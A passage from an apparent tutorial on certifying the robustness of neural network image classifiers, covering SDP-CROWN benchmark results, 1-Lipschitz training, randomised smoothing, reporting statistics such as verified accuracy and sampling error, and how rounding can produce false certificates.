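Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. Starting from x0 with epsilon = 1.03, it ends at about (0.73, 1.23), where the margin is still 0.04. Every small move along the edge of the ball raises the margin, so the attack stops there. It misses (1.02, 0.5), which lies in the same ball and has class 2. Starting the attack from several random points makes such failures less likely but cannot rule them out.

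### Results for SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on nine networks and the first 200 test images of each dataset. They measured verified accuracy, the share of images that a network both classifies correctly and is certified for. A PGD attack gave a ceiling, since no verifier can certify an image with a known counterexample. GCP-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound and with extra linear constraints, known as cutting planes. The table shows verified accuracy in percent for five of the networks:

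| Network | Epsilon | PGD ceiling | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | alpha-CROWN | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 hidden units | 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 | 41 | 1.5 | 29 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.12 million parameters | 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.47 million parameters | 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

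On the largest CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN certified 127 of the 200 images and alpha-CROWN certified 5. The attack found no counterexample for another 18 correctly classified images that SDP-CROWN could not certify, so their status is unknown. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, alpha-CROWN took 47, and GCP-CROWN took 286, close to its limit of 300. The norm product took only 1.2 seconds in total to compute, but it certified far more images than alpha-CROWN or GCP-CROWN.

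This reverses the ranking from 2018, when Fast-Lin did much better than the norm product. The difference comes from the training. Weng and colleagues used ordinary networks, whose spectral norms have a large product. Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks to keep that product small. They first trained each network normally, then trained a new one to imitate its outputs, with a penalty on the spectral norms. This favours both the norm product and SDP-CROWN, which uses spectral norms to enclose the later layers.

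The retraining lowered accuracy. The small MNIST network classified only 79% of images correctly and the large one 89.5%, although ordinary training usually takes even small MNIST networks above 95%. The largest CIFAR-10 network reached 74%, with an L2 radius of only 8/255. That is half the typical length of the rounding error in a CIFAR-10 image, so these certificates cover very little. The other CIFAR-10 results, at 24/255, are better evidence that the method works at a meaningful radius.

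SDP-CROWN leads on the other networks but not on the small MNIST network, where GCP-CROWN certified 41% of images and the full semidefinite method certified 53%, just below the upper bound of 54%. The network has only 200 hidden units, so branch and bound can resolve many of the unstable ones within the time limit, and the full semidefinite program is still small enough to solve. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image on this network, while GCP-CROWN took 173. For a network this small, it makes sense to run SDP-CROWN first and then use a more precise method on the images it fails to certify.

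### Verification research since SDP-CROWN

Later work tries to remove the dependence on special training. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that tight L2 verification is still limited to networks trained for a small Lipschitz constant, because the regions enclosing each layer's inputs are crude. Their successor to SDP-CROWN describes these regions with affine-image constraints and optimises the linear bounds for the resulting shape. It keeps the layer-by-layer procedure, so a verifier can combine it with branch and bound.

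*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) and *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) continue work on the convex programs themselves. The second aims at large datasets with many classes.

To get the highest certified accuracy in L2, however, researchers mostly change the classifier rather than the verifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks as the two leading approaches. Neither helps much with certifying an existing ReLU network without changing it.

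### Training a network for large certificates

A network can be robust without being easy to certify. The example network is robust up to a distance of 1, but the Lipschitz certificate proves this only up to 0.75. Training for certifiability aims to increase the certified radius, which for Lipschitz certificates means keeping L small and the margins large.

The usual way to control L is to build a 1-Lipschitz network, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. An affine layer has this property if its spectral norm is at most 1. Many designs go further and use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1, so that the layer does not shrink distances either. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce the constraint:

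- A penalty in the training loss pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality, but only approximately.
- A formula converts unconstrained parameters into a matrix that always satisfies the constraint. For example, the matrix exponential of θ minus its transpose is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
- The optimiser itself moves only among orthogonal matrices.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) instead enforces a global Lipschitz bound during training through semidefinite constraints.

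Besides keeping L small, training has to produce margins large enough to certify the target radius. A hinge loss can encourage this. It equals L·epsilon minus the margin when that difference is positive and zero otherwise, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. In the example with epsilon = 1, the required margin is 2 and the actual margin is 1.5, so the loss is 0.5. Training would continue to change the network at this input even though it is already robust there, because the Lipschitz certificate does not prove that robustness.

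GloRo, another method in the tutorial, adds an extra class whose score is that of the strongest competing class plus the required margin. The network's prediction is certified at radius epsilon exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score. Ordinary classification training on the enlarged set of classes then rewards certified predictions.

The tutorial illustrates the result with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network classified it with a margin of 10.2, but the predicted label changed within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 61/255, or about 0.24, for the same image.

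### Why many 1-Lipschitz networks replace ReLU

A ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, which discards some of the variation that the margin depends on. The next layer can compensate with larger weights if it is unconstrained, but not if it is 1-Lipschitz.

For example, the absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). The first layer has weights 1 and -1, the second has weights 1 and 1, and each has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both layers by √2 reduces each norm to 1, as the constraint requires, but the network then computes |x|/2, so every margin built from it would be half as large.

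GroupSort replaces ReLU and sorts small groups of numbers instead of setting negative ones to zero. For a group of two, it outputs the larger number and then the smaller. If the first layer turns x into x/√2 and -x/√2, sorting gives |x|/√2 and -|x|/√2. A second layer with weights 1/√2 and -1/√2 combines them into |x|, with no shrinkage, and both layers have a spectral norm of 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse, who proposed GroupSort in 2019, proved that suitably constrained networks of this kind can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof concerns L-infinity distance and does not automatically carry over to L2.

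ReLU is suitable in some designs. A residual layer, which adds its input to its output, can compute x + 2·ReLU(-x), which equals |x|. This layer is 1-Lipschitz, although bounding its parts separately would give a larger constant. According to the tutorial, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The case for replacing ReLU therefore applies mainly to plain stacks of layers.

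The definitions used so far also cover GroupSort networks. The larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b - a), so one can rewrite a GroupSort network as a ReLU network with the same outputs and the same robustness radius. The certified radius would be smaller if computed from the rewritten layers, because their spectral norms are larger.

### How far 1-Lipschitz networks have come

Many earlier 1-Lipschitz networks were small by current standards. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks, by up to 8% at an L2 radius of 1. They also report the best results among such networks on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. LipNeXt replaces ReLU with a variant of the absolute value. It also replaces convolutions with orthogonal matrices and shifts of the image, which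 makes the 1-Lipschitz constraint easier to maintain.

More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 result in which doubling the training set increased certified accuracy by about 5%, and several groups have added images from generative models for this reason. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with certificates of comparable size. The standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies functions of the input together.

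All of these certificates depend on L being a true upper bound, and software can get this wrong. The power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the correct value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overestimates the radius. In the example, an estimate of 1.4 instead of 2 would falsely certify a radius of 1.07, which is greater than the distance to the nearest change of class. Brau and colleagues describe a more serious case in the original GloRo software. Tobler and colleagues exploited the software's errors to obtain a certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58 for a network that had adversarial examples within that distance.

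### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a classifier that returns the label the original network gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. If the top two labels have probabilities pA and pB under this noise, the smoothed classifier keeps its label within an L2 distance of (σ/2)·(q(pA) - q(pB)), where q is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At x0 with σ = 0.5, the example network returns class 1 at least 96% of the time, which gives a radius of about 0.88. For a large network, the probabilities have to be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and certification is slow because the network must be run many times. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports certification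 nearly ten times as fast. Randomised smoothing doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it works for models that are too large for the other verifiers. But the guarantee does not extend to the ReLU network itself. If that network assigned class 2 to a tiny region at a distance of 0.1 from x0, the noise would rarely land there, and the radius of 0.88 would hardly change.

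## Checking many inputs and reporting the result

A certificate covers a ball around one input, so to judge a whole network, researchers run a verifier on many test inputs and summarise the outcomes in one or two numbers. Different reasonable summaries can rank the same networks differently.

### Verified accuracy, frequency and severity

Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a fixed epsilon. Brau and colleagues call this certified robust accuracy and distinguish it from robust accuracy, the share of inputs at which the network is correct and truly epsilon-robust. A verifier can fail to certify a robust input, so on any test set the verified accuracy is at most the robust accuracy.

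Bastani and colleagues proposed two statistics based on the robustness radius. The adversarial frequency at epsilon is the share of inputs whose radius is at most epsilon. The adversarial severity is the average radius of those inputs. A smaller severity is worse because the nearest counterexamples are closer. Neither statistic depends on how far a radius exceeds epsilon.

Suppose we know the exact L2 radii of two networks at ten test inputs, sorted here by size. Each network misclassifies one input.

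| Network | Radii |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 (misclassified), 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 (misclassified), 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 |

At epsilon = 1, six of network A's radii are at most 1, so its adversarial frequency is 60%. Those six add up to 3.3, which gives a severity of 0.55. The network is correct at the other four inputs, so its verified accuracy is 40%. The same calculation gives the other columns:

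| | A, epsilon 0.4 | B, epsilon 0.4 | A, epsilon 1 | B, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accuracy | 70% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Adversarial frequency | 20% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Adversarial severity | 0.25 | undefined | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Network B is better at radius 0.4 and network A is better at radius 1. At 0.4, network A's verified accuracy and adversarial frequency add up to 90%, because neither includes the misclassified input. Verified accuracy only counts correctly classified inputs. Adversarial frequency compares labels with the network's own prediction, so it treats this input as robust at 0.4 because its radius is 0.6.

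Two networks can also rank differently on frequency and severity. At epsilon = 1, network A has fewer inputs with a counterexample, but its counterexamples are closer on average. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases, and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. For a CIFAR-10 network with 91.3% test accuracy, they estimated a frequency of 61.5% at an L-infinity epsilon of 20 grey levels. The severity was only 2.82 grey levels, so most of the counterexamples were far closer than the threshold, which the frequency alone does not show.

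### The distribution of radii

We can plot verified accuracy against epsilon instead of choosing one epsilon. In the invented example, network B leads between 0.2 and 0.7, the two networks are tied from 0.7 to 0.9, and network A leads above 0.9. Both networks have a median radius of 0.85, so reporting only the median would not show these differences.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, found a reversal of this kind in real networks. They estimated L-infinity radii for 12 MNIST networks on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. At epsilon = 0.012, a commonly used value, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first network's share was 49% and the second's was 66%, so testing only at 0.012 would have favored the network that is less robust at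 0.04.

Finding a distribution takes much more computation than testing at one epsilon. Bosman and colleagues chose among 200 values of epsilon with a form of bisection that runs two queries at once. If the verifier proves robustness at the larger value or finds a counterexample at the smaller one, the other query is unnecessary. The search still averaged about 12 queries and almost two hours per training image, for networks that are small by current standards.

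Bosman and colleagues then tested whether the results carry over to new images, and found no significant difference between the radii on training and test images for any network. They conclude that measuring the training images is enough, but the test is too weak to support that. With fewer than 100 images in each group, it would detect a difference only if the two distributions were roughly 20 percentage points apart at some epsilon. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. This could help to estimate radii for unseen images, though a sample of this size gives little information about the rare images with very small radii. The radii for most of the adversarially trained networks they examined did not follow this distribution.

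An image with a large radius for one network may have a small one for another. On test images, the average rank correlation between two networks' radii was 0.39, where 1 would mean that both networks ranked the images identically. Developers whose application has a few especially important inputs should therefore check those inputs on the network they will use.

### Misclassified inputs, time-outs and unknown answers

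Verifying a test set sorts the inputs into four groups: misclassified, certified, refuted by a counterexample, and undecided. An input is undecided if the verifier runs out of time or memory, or returns "unknown". Verified accuracy is the fraction of all tested inputs that are correctly classified and certified, so undecided inputs count as failures. Counting them as robust instead gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

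On the largest CIFAR-10 network that Chiu and colleagues tested, SDP-CROWN certified 127 of 200 images and left 18 undecided, so the robust accuracy on the 200 images is between 63.5% and 72.5%. Dropping the undecided images would give 127 out of 182, or 69.8%, but this assumes that they are as likely to be robust as the rest. That assumption may not hold, because verifiers tend to leave inputs undecided when their radius is close to epsilon.

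Misclassified inputs count as failures at any radius, so they need no verification. Bosman and colleagues instead leave them out of both the count and the total. The test accuracy of their networks ranges from 75.7% to 99.6%. If the least accurate network were robust at every image it classified correctly, it would score 100% under their convention, but its verified accuracy would be 75.7%. Their convention also means that each network is judged on a different set of images. It is reasonable for studying robustness separately from accuracy, but a report that uses it should also give the accuracy.

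Time-outs affect a radius distribution too. If the verifier certifies a radius of 0.003, times out at 0.005 and finds a counterexample at 0.007, Bosman and colleagues record 0.003. Time-outs and other errors widened the gap between the certified radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample for 61 of 2,301 combinations of image and network. The resulting distribution is a lower bound on the true one. When many queries are undecided, a plot should show two curves, one of certified radii and one of the distances to the counterexamples found.

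If we estimate the radii with an attack, some will be too large, so the adversarial frequency will be too low. The severity can be too high or too low. Suppose an attack on network A finds a counterexample at 1.1 for the input whose radius is 0.9. At epsilon = 1, this input drops out of the average and the severity falls from 0.55 to 0.48, which makes the network look less robust than it is. If the attack instead overestimates the radius of 0.2 as 0.5, the severity rises to 0.60, and the network looks more robust than it is.

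### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the inputs a network may receive, so another sample would give a different verified accuracy. For a share p measured on n randomly chosen inputs, an approximate 95% confidence interval extends

1.96 · √(p·(1 - p)/n)

on either side. For 63.5% on 200 images, this is 1.96 · √(0.635 · 0.365/200) = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 56.8% to 70.2%. Reducing it to one point either way would take about 8,900 images, which is nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set. For network A's 40% on ten inputs, the formula gives 30 points either way, so such a small sample is useful only for practising the arithmetic.

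The formula fails when every input passes, because it then gives an interval of zero width. If 100 random inputs all pass, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate all 100 would pass about one time in twenty.

Comparing two methods on the same images gives a more precise estimate of their difference than treating the results as independent samples. On the network above, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images and the norm product 47.5%, a difference of 16 points. Treating the samples as independent gives an interval of ±9.6 points. If SDP-CROWN certified every image that the norm product did, the methods disagreed on only 32 images, all certified by SDP-CROWN alone, and the interval shrinks to about ±5 points. A report that compares methods should give the number of inputs on which they disagree.

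These intervals are valid only if the test images are a random sample of the inputs that matter. They do not account for a change of camera or a different mix of objects. The first 200 images of a test set, which Chiu and colleagues used, are close to a random sample only if the images are in arbitrary order.

### Overfitting to one attack

Bastani and colleagues wanted measures that do not depend on an attack because researchers often trained a network against one attack and then tested it with the same one, which hides overfitting.

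To measure the effect, they took LeNet, a small convolutional network, gave it ReLU units and trained it on MNIST. They then retrained two copies for two rounds each. In each round, they searched for adversarial examples near the training images, added them to the training set and continued training. For one copy they used the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues, and for the other their own linear program, which searches the home region. Finally, they measured all the networks with both searches, at an L-infinity epsilon of 20 grey levels:

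| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency by optimiser | Frequency by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the optimiser's examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the linear program's examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Retraining on the optimiser's examples reduced the number of failures the optimiser found by a quarter, but the number the linear program found fell by only 2.5%, from 715 to 697 on the 10,000 test images. A drop this small could be due to chance. The network retrained on the linear program's examples improved under both searches.

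The comparison was not perfectly even. Rounding an adversarial example to whole pixel values can undo the change of label, so both searches had to find examples where the wrong label won by a minimum margin. The margin was 3.0 for the linear program but only 0.15 for the optimiser, which found far fewer examples when the margin was larger. The linear program's larger margin may have made its examples better training data. This could explain part of the difference between the retrained networks, but not why the optimiser's results showed progress that hardly appeared in the linear program's.

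A weaker attack would have been even more misleading. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack, using a step of the same 20 grey levels, found an adversarial example in the original network for only one of the 10,000 test images. The linear program found them for 7.15% of the images.

Adversarial frequency by definition depends only on the true radii, not on any attack. The published estimates still come from searches for adversarial examples, so ruling out overfitting to an attack requires certified lower bounds on the radii.

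### Checking each input at run time

We cannot tell from a verified accuracy of 63.5% whether the network is robust at the next input it receives. The certificates from the test set rarely help, because a new photograph is usually much farther from every test image than that image's certified radius. One solution is to check each input as it arrives and abstain when the check fails.

Lipschitz bounds make this practical. Given a bound L_j on the Lipschitz constant of the margin over each rival class j, the system computes the scores for a new input and answers only if the margin over each class j exceeds L_j·epsilon. The check adds almost no time to running the network. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, points out that attaching most other certification methods to a network in this way makes it too slow or too limited to be useful. The extra class in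 their GloRo training represents abstention.

Abstention also avoids the problem that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, replaces this goal with the requirement that any two inputs within epsilon of each other get the same label, unless the system abstains on at least one of them. A band of abstention then separates the regions of different classes. The Lipschitz check makes this band more than 2·epsilon wide. If the margin of class 1 over class 2 is above L·epsilon at one input and below -L·epsilon at another, it changes by more than 2·L·epsilon between them, so the inputs must be more than 2·epsilon apart.

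In the example network, L is 2, so with epsilon = 0.3 the system answers only if the margin between the scores is more than 0.6. It answers class 1 at x0, where the margin is 1.5. On the line running right from x0, it abstains from x1 = 0.7 to x1 = 1.3, exactly 0.3 on each side of the boundary. Near the upper ray, where the margin changes more slowly, it abstains more than necessary. For example, the network is robust at (0, 1.5) for epsilon = 0.3, since the radius there is 0.354, but the system abstains because the margin is only 0.5.

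The check also protects against inputs altered before they reach the system. If an attacker changes an input by at most epsilon and the altered input passes, the network gives the original the same label, because every input within epsilon of the altered one has that label. The attacker therefore cannot make the system answer with a different label, but may be able to make it abstain. At x0 with epsilon = 0.5, the required margin is 1. Moving x0 by 0.5 straight towards the upper ray reduces its margin from 1.5 to 0.79, so the system abstains. To guarantee an answer after any change of size epsilon, the original margin has to exceed 2·L·epsilon.

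A system that abstains on some inputs can still answer others wrongly. If network A could check its exact radius at epsilon = 0.4, it would answer eight of the ten inputs, seven correctly and one wrongly. At epsilon = 1 it would answer only four, all correctly. A report on such a system should state how often it answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) reduces unnecessary abstention by certifying a set of labels. Suppose the scores are 3.1, 2.9 and -1.0, and no margin can fall by more than 1 within the ball. The first class leads the second by only 0.2, so the ordinary check fails. But both lead the third by at least 3.9, so the system can guarantee that they remain the top two. This suits inputs with more than one reasonable label, as long as whoever uses the answer can work with a set of them.

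### Rounding and false certificates

Most proofs of robustness assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results, so a proved property can fail when the network runs. The verifier also rounds, so it may compute a bound that is slightly too favourable.

A network computed with rounding does not have a Lipschitz constant in the usual sense. Suppose a computer rounds the example network's scores to one decimal place. At (0, 0.549) the first score is 1.451, which rounds to 1.5, and at (0, 0.551) it is 1.449, which rounds to 1.4. The inputs are 0.002 apart and the rounded scores differ by 0.1, a ratio of 50. The ratio becomes arbitrarily large as the inputs move closer together, provided their scores still round to different values.

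Rounding errors break a certificate more easily when the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero. The Lipschitz certificate at x0 covers a radius of 0.75, within which the margin never falls below 0.439, so only a very large rounding error could change the class. A complete verifier can certify a radius of 0.99999, where the remaining margin is only 0.00002. At (1.5, 0.5), however, the Lipschitz method certifies the exact radius, 0.5, which leaves no margin at the boundary of the ball.

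Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this reserve is enough in practice. With 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. He then searched at the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, using test images and altered images with whole grey levels. He found no false certificates for normally trained networks, but the search was an attack and could have missed some. Murray also shows that someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors large enough to cause false certificates at those radii, while the network keeps nearly all of its test accuracy. Rounding therefore matters most for networks from an untrusted source.

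**Outward rounding.** A verifier can keep its own calculations sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For example, Fast-Lip certifies a radius of 1.5/√5 = 0.67082... at x0. Ordinary rounding to three decimals gives 0.671, which is slightly more than the method proves. Rounding down gives 0.670. A verifier has to round Lipschitz constants up, because they are upper bounds. Outward rounding does not account for rounding in the network's own operations unless the verifier also models those operations.

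If rounding changes a margin by at most D anywhere in the ball, a computed margin above L·epsilon + 2D is enough to certify robustness. The 2D covers the errors at x0 and at the altered input. With scores rounded to one decimal, D is 0.05 in the example network, and the certified radius at x0 falls from 0.75 to (1.5 - 0.1)/2 = 0.70. Proving a value for D is difficult, but a guessed value may be too small. Murray derives a bound by following the rounding error through the layers and checking that no number becomes too large for the computer to represent. The stricter check lowers verified accuracy only slightly on most of his networks. The drop is larger on CIFAR-10, but he recovers most of the lost accuracy by comparing the network's outputs with a more precise computation before deployment.

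**Checkable proofs.** A verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check in exact arithmetic, so users need to trust only the checker. The formula showing that the example network's margin is at least 1 - r² is such a proof. Proofs for larger networks may be very long, because a complete verifier may have to consider a huge number of activation patterns.

**Formally verified certifiers.** Another option is to prove that the certifier's code is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for a Lipschitz certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The program uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. The proof covers details that papers often leave out, such as ties between classes, which go to the class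 listed first. During this work, they found the errors in the original GloRo software, two programming mistakes and one caused by rounding.

Their proof still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, and Murray's later work removes this assumption. He checked the theory in Rocq, another proof assistant, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without a formal proof. It handles networks without convolutions and assumes standard rounding rules, which some hardware and software do not follow by default. It takes milliseconds per input. Murray used it on a test set of 500,000 inputs, which is large enough to keep the sampling error below 0.15 percentage points.

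### What a report must state

Readers need the following details to interpret or reproduce a result such as "verified accuracy 63.5%". The last column gives these details for a certificate at x0 in the example network.

| Item | What to state | Example network |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | How the report measures distance | L2 |
| Epsilon and its units | The radius and the scale of the inputs, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 255 | 0.7, in the units of x1 and x2 |
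| Preprocessing | Any resizing or normalisation, and whether the ball applies before or after it | None |
| Allowed inputs | The whole ball, or only valid inputs such as pixel values from 0 to 1 | Every point in the plane |
| Tie rule | Which class wins a tie, or whether ties count as failures | Ties count as failures |
| Reference label | The network's prediction or the dataset label | Predicted label, class 1 |
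| Inputs tested | How many, how chosen, and how many were misclassified, certified, refuted and undecided | One, (0, 0.5), certified |
| Method | The verifier, its version and settings, and the attack used for the upper bound | Margin divided by the product of spectral norms; no attack |
| Arithmetic | The number format of the deployed network, and whether the proof accounts for rounding | Exact real numbers |
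| Time limit | The limit per input and the hardware | None; calculated by hand |
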